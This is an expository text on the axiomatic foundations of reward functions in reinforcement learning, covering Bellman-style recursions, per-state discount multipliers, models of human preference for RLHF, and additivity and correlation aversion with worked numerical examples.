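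The four VNM axioms, applied to lotteries over prospects, give a utility U(s, Π) for each prospect. Pitis states them in terms of strict preference, with asymmetry and negative transitivity in place of completeness and transitivity. Asymmetry means if L is better than M, then M is not better than L. Negative transitivity means if L is not better than M, and M is not better than N, then L is not better than N. The two versions are equivalent if "at least as good" means "not strictly worse."

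### Three more axioms

The first addition, irrelevance of unrealizable actions, makes the agent indifferent between (s, Π) and (s, Ω) if the two policies produce the same process from s, even if they prescribe different actions in situations that can never arise. We can therefore write aΠ for "take action a now and follow Π afterward" without specifying the policy's first action in any other state.

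Dynamic consistency connects preferences before and after an action. Let T(s, a) be the lottery over next states that results from taking a in s. The axiom requires that

(s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω).

The agent must rank plans for the next step onward the same way just before it takes the current action and just after, while the next state is still unknown. Once it learns the next state, its ranking may change. A driver might prefer taking the highway to taking side streets because the highway is usually faster, then wish she had chosen the side streets when she finds the highway blocked.

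Let ΠₙΩ be the policy that follows Π for n steps and Ω after that. Horizon continuity requires U(s, ΠₙΩ) to converge to U(s, Π) as n grows, so the effect of switching policies on utility approaches zero as the switch is delayed.

This axiom excludes the example from the previous section, in which the agent can keep putting off a reward of 1 without reducing it. It does so because waiting n times and then stopping is worth 1 for every n, but waiting forever is worth 0.

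Let Π be an optimal policy. Taking its first action and then restarting Π from the next state is at least as good as continuing with Π, because Π is optimal from every state. Repeating this argument shows that the agent can take Π's first action for the current state at each of n steps, then restart Π, and still do at least as well. By horizon continuity, the same is true if the agent chooses actions this way forever. Pitis concludes that if an optimal policy exists, there is also an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

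### The Bellman relation

From these axioms, Pitis derives a version of the Bellman equation, the recursion at the heart of dynamic programming. For each state s and action a, there are a reward r(s, a) and a positive multiplier m(s, a) such that, for every policy Π,

U(s, aΠ) = r(s, a) + m(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where E is the average over the possible next states s′.

To prove this, fix s and a and let the later policy vary. Define

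f(Π) = U(s, aΠ) and g(Π) = E[U(s′, Π)].

The value f(Π) is the utility of taking action a and then following Π, while g(Π) is the expected utility of starting afresh in the next state and following Π from there. Dynamic consistency implies that f and g rank policies the same way.

Both functions are also linear. A policy can begin with a coin toss that decides between Π and Ω, and the proof treats this as an even lottery over the two. Its value is then ½f(Π) + ½f(Ω) under f and ½g(Π) + ½g(Ω) under g, and other probabilities work similarly. Two linear utility functions that represent the same ranking differ only by a positive affine transformation, so f(Π) = r + m·g(Π) for some constants r and m > 0. These constants may depend on s and a, which we held fixed, but not on Π. The proof does not use horizon continuity.

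In the argument for trajectories, the multiplier could depend on the whole transition, including the next state, because memorylessness compares futures that follow one particular transition and so gives each transition its own affine transformation. The argument for policies is similar, but dynamic consistency compares averages over next states, so there is only one transformation for each state and action.

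The running example shows the difference. Suppose the agent follows a detour sign that leads to the park or the bakery with equal probability. Let the multipliers of 0.5 and 5 take effect on arrival there, and let nothing more change on the way to the square. Consider two plans:

- Plan A: the restaurant after the park, the museum after the bakery
- Plan B: the museum after the park, the restaurant after the bakery

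If the agent started afresh at the park or the bakery, the restaurant would be worth 4 and the museum 1. Both plans would then have an expected utility of 2.5, so the agent would be indifferent. Before it follows the sign, however, plan A is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 6 = 5.5 and plan B is worth ½ × 3.5 + ½ × 21 = 12.25, so it prefers plan B. This difference in preference violates dynamic consistency but not memorylessness.

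One can remove the conflict here by changing how the agent compares starting states. Let a fresh start at the bakery count ten times as much as before, so that the restaurant is worth 40 from there and the museum 10. A reward of 2 and a single multiplier of 0.5 for following the sign now reproduce both values:

- Plan A: 2 + 0.5 × (½ × 4 + ½ × 10) = 5.5
- Plan B: 2 + 0.5 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 40) = 12.25

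The agent makes the same choices after the detour sign as before, but its hypothetical preferences between starting states differ. This adjustment can fail if other actions also lead to the park and the bakery and require a different ratio between them.

### The Cliff Example

Most work in reinforcement learning uses the same discount factor γ, a number below 1, at every step. Pitis uses an example to show that the axioms do not require this. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. It can move down one level at a time but never up. The table lists the utilities of seven routes.

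| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| From the middle, down to the low path at once | 80 |
| From the middle, one step along the path, then down | 70 |
| From the high path, down to the middle and then the low path at once | 70 |
| From the high path, one step along the path, then down as above | 60 |

Delaying the descent by one step costs 10 on the middle path and 10 on the high path. With a fixed discount factor and one state per path, each further step of delay costs γ times as much as the one before. Never going down therefore costs 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1 − γ) on either path. The resulting utilities are

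- middle path forever: 80 − 10/(1 − γ)
- high path forever: 70 − 10/(1 − γ)

If γ = 0.9, these are −20 and −30. The middle path is 10 points ahead whatever the discount factor, although the high path is 50 points ahead in the table. Rescaling the utilities does not help, because a positive affine transformation preserves their order.

Using a separate multiplier for each path solves the problem. In the table, staying on the middle path forever is worth 80 less than going down at once, so 10/(1 − m) = 80 and m = 0.875. On the high path the difference is 20, so m = 0.5. Pitis gives a full set of rewards and multipliers that reproduces the table and satisfies all seven axioms.

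| Step | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Along the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| From middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Along the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| From high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Along the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

### Whether a multiplier can exceed one

All the multipliers in this table are below 1, but the Bellman relation only requires them to be positive. Two earlier works on preferences over time, by Richard Meyer (1976) and Larry Epstein (1983), arrived at the same recursion and concluded that no multiplier can exceed 1. As Pitis reconstructs it, their argument has four premises:

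- Every infinite trajectory has a utility of its own.
- These utilities all lie between some fixed lower and upper bounds.
- Every sequence of states and actions counts as a trajectory, including one that repeats the same state and action any number of times.
- The agent is not indifferent between all trajectories.

Suppose some state and action have a multiplier m above 1. Take two trajectories with different utilities, and put n repetitions of that state and action in front of both. Each repetition multiplies the difference in utility by m, so the difference becomes mⁿ times as large. If m = 1.1, for example, 100 repetitions make it almost 14,000 times as large. With enough repetitions it exceeds any bound, which contradicts the second premise. (Pitis's version first argues that the repeated step must have zero reward, but comparing two trajectories makes that unnecessary.)

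Pitis rejects the first premise. In his framework only prospects have utilities of their own, and one can value a trajectory only by adding up its weighted rewards. This sum may be infinite even if every prospect has a finite utility. To show this, he makes the high path slippery. Each attempt to stay on it now fails half the time and lands the agent on the middle path, and the multiplier for the attempt is 1.2 instead of 0.5. If the agent always tries to stay and goes straight down to the low path once it slips, its utility x satisfies

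x = 25 + 1.2 × (½x + ½ × 80),

so x = 182.5. A trajectory that never left the high path would have infinite utility, but its probability is zero. Trajectories on which the agent slips late also have very high utilities. Slipping on the 20th step gives about 7,700, but the probability of this is less than one in a million.

Pitis also rejects the third premise. Even if we required every possible trajectory to have a bounded utility, the argument would rely on sequences that may be impossible. His example is a chess game in which a player repeatedly makes the opening move e4. A chess-playing agent has no reason to hold preferences about such a game.

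Horizon continuity leads to Meyer and Epstein's conclusion whenever an action is certain to return the agent to the same state, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems. Suppose action a does this in state s, and compare two policies Π and Ω that the agent might follow after n repetitions of a. The difference in utility is mⁿ[U(s, Π) − U(s, Ω)]. Horizon continuity implies that both utilities converge to that of taking a forever as n grows, so the difference must shrink to zero. If the agent is not indifferent between Π and Ω in state s, then m is less than 1.

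A multiplier above 1 is therefore possible only where the agent cannot be sure of repeating the step, as at the bakery or on the slippery path. Pitis proves a more general result for processes with finitely many states. If the agent's utilities vary enough from policy to policy, the expected product of the multipliers over n steps approaches zero as n grows, under every policy that depends only on the current state. The previous section assumed a condition of this kind to guarantee that optimal policies exist, but here it follows from the axioms.

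### The optimizing MDP

A fixed discount factor can still lead the agent to the right behavior. Let U*(s) be the best utility available from state s, and U*(s, a) the utility of taking action a in s and behaving optimally afterward. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, define a new reward

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)].

Rearranging gives U*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)]. This is the Bellman equation for optimal behavior with reward R and discount factor γ, so the best policy and its value are the same as before. Pitis calls the resulting Markov decision process (MDP) the optimizing MDP and proves that R is the only reward that matches both U*(s) and U*(s, a) for a given γ.

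The match does not extend to worse policies. In the original Cliff Example, the best policy always goes down, and its utility is 100 from the low path, 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path. With γ = 0.9, the new reward is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 for a step along the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 for a step along the high path. Staying on the middle path forever then has a value of −20 instead of its true utility of 0, and staying on the high path forever has a value of −30 instead of 50.

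The same error affects choices that the agent does face, although it would never have to choose between these two routes because they begin in different states. From the high path, the agent could stay there forever, which is worth 50, or go down to the middle path and stay there, which is worth −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2. In the optimizing MDP, the values of these plans are −30 and −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the worse plan has the higher value.

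Pitis also derives a formula for how far a policy's true utility falls below the optimum, given the shortfall in the optimizing MDP. For a policy that stays in one state forever with multiplier m, it reduces to

true shortfall = [(1 − γ)/(1 − m)] × shortfall in the optimizing MDP.

In the optimizing MDP, staying on the middle path and staying on the high path both fall 100 short of the best policy from the same state. The true shortfalls are (0.1/0.125) × 100 = 80 and (0.1/0.5) × 100 = 20, respectively. A learning program may never find the best policy, and the fixed-discount reward can then lead it to choose the wrong policy from among the suboptimal ones.

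### How people judge partial trajectories

Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way to ask people which prospects they prefer. In practice, researchers show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and ask which is better. A program then searches for a reward function that fits their answers. This is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it requires an assumption about what people base their answers on.

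Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people tend to choose the clip with the lower regret. The usual assumption is that they tend to choose the one with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. The regret of an action is the best expected return available before the action minus the expected return of taking it and behaving optimally afterward. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its actions. For the driver on the blind bend, overtaking has a regret of 0 − (−9.01) = 9.01, whether she crashes or gets home early.

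If people judge only outcomes, their answers may not reveal which risks they want an agent to take. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that yields 0 and a risky one that yields either w or −10 with equal probability. Someone who always chooses the clip with the higher return will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, for any positive w. Their answers are therefore the same for w = 9, when the agent should play safe, and w = 11, when it should take the risk. Someone who judges by regret answers differently in the two cases, preferring the safe clip to both risky ones when w is 9 and both risky clips to the safe one when w is 11.

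To find out how people actually choose, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and some squares have coins that add a dollar or roadblocks that subtract one. The participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 based on their survey answers and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 judgments.

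The researchers scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people chose. Random guessing has a loss of 0.693, while the partial return model had a loss of 0.620 and the regret model 0.573. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favor the clip that improved the van's position more.

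A more flexible model, with a loss of 0.548, gave separate weights to the partial return and to the values of the first and last states. A state's value is the best return available from it. Relative to a weight of 1 for the partial return, the last state's value had a weight of 0.94 and the first state's had −0.53. These weights would be 1 and −1 under the regret model, and both would be 0 under the partial return model. People therefore cared about the van's final position almost as much as the rewards during the clip, but they corrected for its starting position only about half as much as the regret model requires.

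This experiment cannot show whether people judge decisions or outcomes, because nothing in the game happened by chance. Without chance, the regret of a clip equals the value of its first state minus the sum of its partial return and the value of its last state. The same formula describes someone who judges only outcomes but counts the last state as an outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they choose.

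People may also be wrong about what will happen after a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one clip the robot takes a single step and ends at the left edge, while in the other it takes two steps and ends closer to the treasure. Someone who believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right may prefer the first clip. If the belief is false, a program built to treat people's judgments of regret as correct will infer that they attach a large reward to the left edge.

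Marklund and Van Roy propose that people choose between clips by bootstrapped return, the sum of the rewards in a clip plus their own estimate of the value of its last state. They assume that a reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries of infinite trajectories. They also assume that the person imagines every clip continuing under the same policy and transition probabilities, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the resulting lottery. The imagined continuation need not be accurate, but the starting state must not affect how often the process visits each state in the long run.

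These assumptions imply that some reward function and some set of state values explain the person's choices between clips. In any such explanation, the reward function also represents her preferences over the infinite lotteries. Her mistaken beliefs affect the state values, but they can change the reward function only by adding the same constant at every step. The reward function still represents the same preferences, because infinite trajectories have no last step and so all gain the constant equally often.

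The theorem treats a clip as part of a larger lottery, much like a prospect, but only for what happens after the clip ends. Within the clip, people are still assumed to count the rewards that actually occurred, so the lucky driver gets credit for her early arrival. Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on simulated choices, not human ones.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied whether researchers can change how people judge. In the delivery game without chance, showing people either the partial return or the regret of each clip moved their choices toward that measure, as did teaching them to calculate it. The effect of teaching partial return carried over to a new game, but that of teaching regret did not. Even so, untrained people in the new game followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial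 return.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people in each group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly toward partial return compared with asking which path people preferred. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not move choices significantly toward regret.

The researchers then added chance to the game with tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from its destination and a bad one when it is close, regardless of where the van comes out. One group of ten people chose the path that reflected better decision-making. Another ten chose the path they would "prefer to start with," a question meant to draw attention to the rewards and the final position. Compared with a third group of ten, who simply chose the path they preferred, neither group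 moved significantly toward the standard its question was meant to elicit. The "prefer to start with" question instead moved people significantly toward regret, the standard for judging decisions. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the other question.

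## Additive preferences give a plain sum of rewards

In the delivery game, hitting a sheep costs 50 dollars whatever the van has done before. The value of a trip is a plain sum of rewards, so every multiplier equals 1. Memorylessness does not guarantee this, since it allows the stop at the bakery to multiply all later rewards by five. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive the plain sum from a stronger axiom, additivity.

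### The axiom

Under memorylessness, the past cannot change which of two futures is better. Under additivity, it cannot change how much better that future is either. To express "how much" in terms of preferences, the axiom places the two futures inside larger lotteries whose other parts may differ. For every state s, all trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in s, all lotteries L and M that start in s, any lotteries N and K, and every probability p,

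p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K

if and only if

p(τ₂·L) + (1−p)N ≿ p(τ₂·M) + (1−p)K.

The lotteries N and K act as compensation. Suppose that roadworks determine the route into town and the agent chooses between two bets on a fair coin:

- Heads, it travels from home to the restaurant. Tails, it gets nothing.
- Heads, it travels from home to the museum. Tails, it starts at the square and goes to the restaurant.

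The agent with multipliers of 0.5 for the park and 5 for the bakery violates additivity because it accepts the compensation on one route and refuses it on the other. If the route leads through the park, the first bet is worth ½ × 5 = 2.5 and the second is worth ½ × 3.5 + ½ × 4 = 3.75. If it leads past the bakery, the first is worth ½ × 21 = 10.5 and the second is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5.

In terms of utility, the agent weakly prefers the first lottery in the axiom when

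p[u(τ₁·L) − u(τ₁·M)] ≥ (1−p)[u(K) − u(N)].

We can make the right side as large or as small as we like compared with the left by varying p, N and K. So the comparison comes out the same for τ₁ and τ₂ in every case only if the difference in square brackets on the left is the same for both pasts.

Memorylessness follows in two steps. Let τ₂ be the empty trajectory, let N = K, and choose p = ½. The axiom then becomes

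½(τ₁·L) + ½N ≿ ½(τ₁·M) + ½N if and only if ½L + ½N ≿ ½M + ½N.

Independence lets us cancel N on both sides, which leaves τ₁·L ≿ τ₁·M if and only if L ≿ M.

### Why every multiplier equals one

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and additivity if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each transition such that

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ)

defines a linear utility function for them. The rewards are unique up to positive scaling.

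Since additivity implies memorylessness, we already have a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition. Take a transition t and a trajectory τ that can follow it, with u(τ) ≠ 0. (If every continuation is exactly as good as stopping, m(t) is arbitrary and we can set it to 1.) The agent must be indifferent between a lottery and itself, whichever order we list the prizes in:

½τ + ½ε ≈ ½ε + ½τ.

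Additivity allows us to put t in front of the first prize on each side:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ≈ ½t + ½τ.

Taking utilities and multiplying by 2 gives r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ). Therefore m(t) = 1.

Conversely, if utility is a sum, replacing τ₁ with τ₂ adds p[u(τ₂) − u(τ₁)] to both sides of the comparison, so the order stays the same.

The running example now requires six numbers, one for each transition, and ten copies of its first stage require 40. If the park is at least as good as the bakery and the restaurant is at least as good as the museum, then a trip to the park and the restaurant must be at least as good as a trip to the bakery and the museum. With multipliers, the second trip could be better, with a utility of 6 compared to 5 for the first.

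As a practical test of whether a task is additive, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recommend asking whether one could optimize each part separately and ignore the parts already fixed. They warn that a task can pass this test without being additive. For example, the exponential agent, for whom earning 10 dollars halves the value of what follows, has multipliers that differ from 1. It can still choose the best gamble at each stage without looking at the others if the gambles are independent. Its difference from an additive agent appears only when the outcomes of several stages depend on the same toss.

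### Two coins

A simpler condition makes this explicit. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh trace it to Meyer (1976), who used it for preferences over numbers that vary with time. For all trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in a state s, and all τ₃ and τ₄ that start there,

½(τ₁·τ₃) + ½(τ₂·τ₄) ≈ ½(τ₁·τ₄) + ½(τ₂·τ₃).

Let τ₁ and τ₃ be the good options at the two stages, and τ₂ and τ₄ the bad ones. The lottery on the left gives the agent either both good options or both bad ones, with equal probability. The lottery on the right always gives one good option and one bad one, and either is equally likely to come first. Each option has probability ½ under both lotteries, and the condition requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

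In the running example, the rewards are 3 for the park, 1 for the bakery, 4 for the restaurant and 1 for the museum. The table compares the two coins when utility is a plain sum and when the multipliers of 0.5 and 5 apply.

| Coin | Heads | Tails | Total, plain sums | Total, with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck together | Park, restaurant | Bakery, museum | 7 + 2 = 9 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Luck spread out | Park, museum | Bakery, restaurant | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3.5 + 21 = 24.5 |

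The expected utilities are half of these totals. With plain sums the coins tie, while the agent with multipliers strictly prefers to spread its luck. For any memoryless agent, the first total minus the second is

[m(τ₁) − m(τ₂)] × [u(τ₃) − u(τ₄)],

which here is (0.5 − 5) × (4 − 1) = −13.5. If the park had the larger multiplier, the agent would prefer to have its luck all at once.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose replacing additivity with the coin condition and memorylessness. The coin condition is enough by itself if it covers empty trajectories. Setting τ₂ = τ₄ = ε turns it into ½(τ₁·τ₃) + ½ε ≈ ½τ₁ + ½τ₃, so u(τ₁·τ₃) = u(τ₁) + u(τ₃).

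An agent that multiplies the future by the same factor below 1 at every step also finds the coins equally good if τ₁ and τ₂ have the same number of steps, because it then discounts what follows them by the same total factor. It violates the condition only when τ₁ and τ₂ differ in length. Experiments that fix the dates of payments therefore test a prediction that plain and discounted sums share.

### Aversion to correlated luck

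Suppose someone must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, the coin decides whether she has two healthy years or two years of illness. In the second, she has one year of each, and the coin decides the order. If her utility is a sum over years, she must be indifferent between the gambles, like the worker choosing between one coin toss for life and a new toss each day. But she may well prefer to be sure of one healthy year, perhaps because she would lose her home if she couldn't work for two years. The main objection to additivity is that it rules out this preference for spreading luck across years.

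Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, described a new type of risk aversion that arises only when outcomes have more than one attribute, and showed that additive utility functions do not have it. Epstein and Tanny (1980), in *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, named it correlation aversion. Their basic operation moves a little probability from outcomes in which one attribute is high and the other low to outcomes in which both are high or both are low, while keeping the probabilities for each attribute taken separately the same. An agent is correlation-averse if this always lowers its expected utility, and correlation-neutral if it never makes a difference. Epstein and Tanny state that an agent is correlation-neutral if and only if its utility has the form a(x₁) + b(x₂).

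Additive agents can dislike risk within a single step. Suppose an agent's utility is the undiscounted sum of the square roots of its income on two dates. The agent values an even chance of 36 or 100 dollars on one date as much as a certain 64 dollars, because ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8. It also values a certain 36 dollars on one date and 100 on the other as much as 64 on both, because 6 + 10 = 2 × 8. The agent therefore dislikes uneven income over time exactly as much as uneven income across the outcomes of a toss, which the VNM axioms alone do not require.

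Experiments suggest that people do not have additive preferences. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) describe the earliest such experiment with real stakes that they could find, which did not involve time. In 1980, Detlof von Winterfeldt asked 18 people about gambles over gasoline and ground beef. One gamble gave an even chance of nothing or both 16 gallons of gasoline and 10 pounds of beef. Another gave an even chance of the gasoline alone or the beef alone. All but two participants showed an aversion to the kind of gamble that gives both goods or neither.

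Andersen and colleagues put similar questions about money to a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. One lottery paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on another, with chance deciding the order. The other paid either the large amount on both dates or the small amount on both. The researchers fitted a model with a parameter that is zero if utility is additive and positive if people are correlation averse. They estimated it at 0.32, significantly above zero. An even chance of receiving 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 on both has an expected total of 3,950 kroner. The model gives this lottery a risk premium of 1,522 kroner, which is how much less than the expected total a person would accept for certain. Ordinary risk aversion accounts for 910 kroner of the premium and correlation aversion for the other 612.

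These figures depend on the formula chosen for utility. *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (Lanier, Miao and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by testing whether any utility function of a given kind could explain a person's choices. Each of 103 students made 41 decisions about how to spend 100 tokens on four assets. Each asset paid out on one side of a coin toss and on one of two dates, eight weeks apart. A type of utility function counted as a good fit if it implied that the student had never wasted more than 5 percent of the budget. Correlation-neutral functions fitted 22.3 percent of the students this well, correlation-averse functions fitted over 75 percent, and functions with no restriction on correlation fitted almost 80 percent.

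The effect was weaker when Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, asked people to value each lottery separately instead of choosing between two. They recruited 256 students and offered 5 or 10 euros, with equal probability, on each of two dates. The two amounts were always the same, always different or independent. On average, the students valued the lottery with different amounts more highly than the one with equal amounts, by 5.6 to 8 percent of the value of the independent lottery. But when the researchers classified the students by their answers for three pairs of dates, 34 to 38 percent were neutral and 12 to 17 percent preferred correlation. Some of this neutrality may come from the method, because the students compared each lottery with sure amounts in 20 steps from 1 to 20 euros, and a difference of 7 percent on a lottery worth about 12 euros is less than one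 step.

Rohde and Yu also found that only 32 to 42 percent of the students had the same attitude toward positive and negative correlation, which poses a problem for expected utility as a whole. The independent lottery gives each of the four pairs of payments probability ¼, so it is an even mixture of the other two lotteries. By the independence axiom, someone who prefers different amounts to equal ones must therefore rank the independent lottery strictly between the other two. Random error could explain part of the difference in attitudes, however. A student who happens to value the independent lottery too highly will seem more averse to positive correlation and less attracted to negative correlation than she is.

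These experiments on payments don't rule out additive preferences over consumption. Suppose a student can save and borrow freely, and her utility is the sum of a concave function, such as the square root, of each day's spending. Under positive correlation she receives a total of 10 or 20 euros, while under negative correlation she is sure of 15. She prefers the sure total because it lets her spend an intermediate amount every day. Epstein and Tanny show that correlation aversion and ordinary risk aversion coincide when only the total matters. This explanation works better for large sums than for small ones. Five euros make almost no difference to a student's spending over a year, so she should hardly mind any of these risks, yet on average the participants disliked them.

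Health seems to show the opposite preference. In *Multivariate risk preferences in the quality‐adjusted life year model* (Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon, 2022), people preferred a positive correlation between quality of life and length of life. This conflicts with a sum of one term for quality and one for length, but not with a sum over years. Suppose each year's reward equals its quality, which is 1 in good health and 0.5 in poor health. A coin flip between 20 good years and 10 poor ones then has an expected reward of (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5, while a coin flip between 20 poor years and 10 good ones has an expected reward of (10 + 10)/2 = 10. A plain sum of yearly rewards therefore favors the positive correlation. Whether preferences are additive depends on how one divides the outcome into parts.

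### Additivity as a description of a task

An agent can prefer to spread its luck and still be consistent. The agent with multipliers satisfies all four VNM axioms and memorylessness, and it ranks the two coins by expected utility. Additivity is therefore hard to defend as a requirement of rationality, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest checking whether it holds for each task. It is plausible for a courier company maximizing average profit over thousands of trips, since one excellent day and one terrible day add up to the same as two ordinary ones. It is less plausible for a hospital generator that can survive one fault but not two.

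Describing the states in more detail can sometimes restore additivity. If "at the square with friends from the bakery" and "at the square, tired from the park" are separate states, the restaurant can have a reward of 20 in the first and 2 in the second, and the museum 5 and 0.5. Plain sums now reproduce all four utilities in the example with multipliers. The coin condition no longer applies to the two routes, because they end in different states. The same method works for the student's savings, because a payment she keeps changes the state in which she receives the next one. The added detail enlarges the set of states, as adding the running total did.

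### Why the older theorems do not apply directly

In economics and decision analysis, Gérard Debreu (1959), Peter Fishburn (1970), and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa (1976) gave conditions under which the utility of an outcome is a sum of separate functions of its attributes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of a flat, whose attributes could be size, location and cost.

These theorems assume that the outcomes form a product space, in which every value of one attribute can occur with every value of the others. The proof of Epstein and Tanny's result for two attributes shows where this matters. Fix a reference level for each attribute, x₀ and y₀. Correlation neutrality requires that

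u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y),

and therefore u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)]. The first term depends only on x and the bracket only on y. But the argument needs the mixed outcomes (x, y₀) and (x₀, y) to exist.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that trajectories do not form a product space, because each transition must start where the previous one ended. A full trip in the running example has three steps, with two possible transitions at each, so a product space would contain eight trips. Only four are possible, because in the other four the agent enters the park and leaves from the bakery, or the reverse. We can exchange whole routes to the square, because they all end in the same state, but not the individual steps within them. The additivity axiom therefore applies only to exchanges of pasts that end in the same state.

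The older theorems also differ in allowing a separate function for each position, so a visit to the restaurant could count for less as the third step of a trip than as the first. In a controlled Markov process, the same transition can occur early, late or alone, and additivity gives it the same reward in every case.

### Recovering preferences from one starting state

We may know only how an agent ranks lotteries of trajectories that begin in one particular state, such as home. Under additivity, this is enough to determine its preferences over all trajectories that start in states reachable from there. Let τ be such a trajectory, and let τ′ be any trajectory that leads from home to its first state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that

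u(τ) = u(τ′·τ) − u(τ′),

and both terms on the right are utilities of trajectories that begin at home. With plain sums, the restaurant has utility 7 − 3 = 4 from the square if we use the park route and 5 − 1 = 4 if we use the bakery.

Memorylessness alone does not allow this, because the difference u(τ′·τ) − u(τ′) is m(τ′)u(τ), and preferences at home do not determine the two factors separately. For example, we could double both multipliers, to 1 for the park and 10 for the bakery, and halve the utilities from the square, to 2 for the restaurant and 0.5 for the museum. The full trips would still have utilities 5, 3.5, 21 and 6. But going from the square to the restaurant, which was better than walking through the park and stopping, would now be worse.

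This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from an agent's behavior. If the agent's preferences are additive, the program can in principle learn everything about the reachable part of the process from choices made at home, but it needs to observe choices between gambles. An agent that always walks through the park to the restaurant reveals only that this is its favorite trip, which many different rewards would explain. If the agent is also indifferent between the trip through the park to the museum and a gamble that gives its favorite trip with probability 0.4 and the bakery and museum otherwise, the program learns that the utility of the park and museum is 40 percent of the way from the lowest utility to the highest, as 4 is between 2 and 7.

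Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward function may represent an agent poorly if the agent's preferences are not additive. Suppose the program observes the agent with multipliers only on trips through the park, where the restaurant is worth 1.5 more than the museum. It will predict that the agent would not give up 2 units of utility before leaving home to secure a table at the restaurant. But on a trip past the bakery the difference is 15, so the agent would give up the 2 units. Averaging the two differences gives 8.25, which is wrong for both routes.

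The program can detect the problem without leaving the starting state. It can offer the agent the two coins, or it can calculate the value of the restaurant by both routes. For the agent with multipliers, the park route gives 5 − 3 = 2 and the bakery route gives 21 − 1 = 20, so no single reward for going to the restaurant fits both routes.

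## Discounted sums and the reward hypothesis

With plain sums, a visit to the restaurant has the same value whether it comes first or after a thousand other steps. Most work in reinforcement learning instead multiplies each reward by γ once for every step that precedes it, so later rewards count for less. Additivity rules out this discounting, while memorylessness allows it along with every other pattern of positive multipliers. Bowling and colleagues propose an axiom, temporal γ-indifference, that specifies the multiplier for each transition.

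Their outcomes are finite histories. A history is a sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and the action the agent takes in response. Any transition can follow any other, even if no environment would produce that sequence. As before, ε is the empty history and t·A is the lottery A with the transition t in front of every prize.

### Comparing differences in preference

A preference relation only ranks lotteries, so it may seem unable to express that the agent prefers A to B by γ times as much as it prefers C to D. In terms of utility, this condition is

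u(A) − u(B) = γ[u(C) − u(D)].

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives u(A) + γu(D) = u(B) + γu(C). If we divide by 1 + γ, the coefficients on each side add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. Each side is then the expected utility of a lottery, and the condition becomes a statement about preferences alone:

[1/(1+γ)]A + [γ/(1+γ)]D ≈ [1/(1+γ)]B + [γ/(1+γ)]C.

Temporal γ-indifference applies this to two futures, with and without a transition in front of them. For every transition t there is a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

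q(t·A) + (1−q)B ≈ q(t·B) + (1−q)A,

where q = 1/(1 + γ(t)) and therefore 1 − q = γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)).

The agent's preference for t·A over t·B is γ(t) times as strong as its preference for A over B. We used the same two gambles to measure a memoryless agent's multiplier.

For example, suppose γ(t) = 0.9, t has a reward of 2, A is worth 10, and B is worth 0. Then t·A is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and t·B is worth 2. The two probabilities are 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526 and 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.474.

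- The lottery on the left is worth 0.526 × 11 + 0.474 × 0 ≈ 5.79.
- The lottery on the right is worth 0.526 × 2 + 0.474 × 10 ≈ 5.79.

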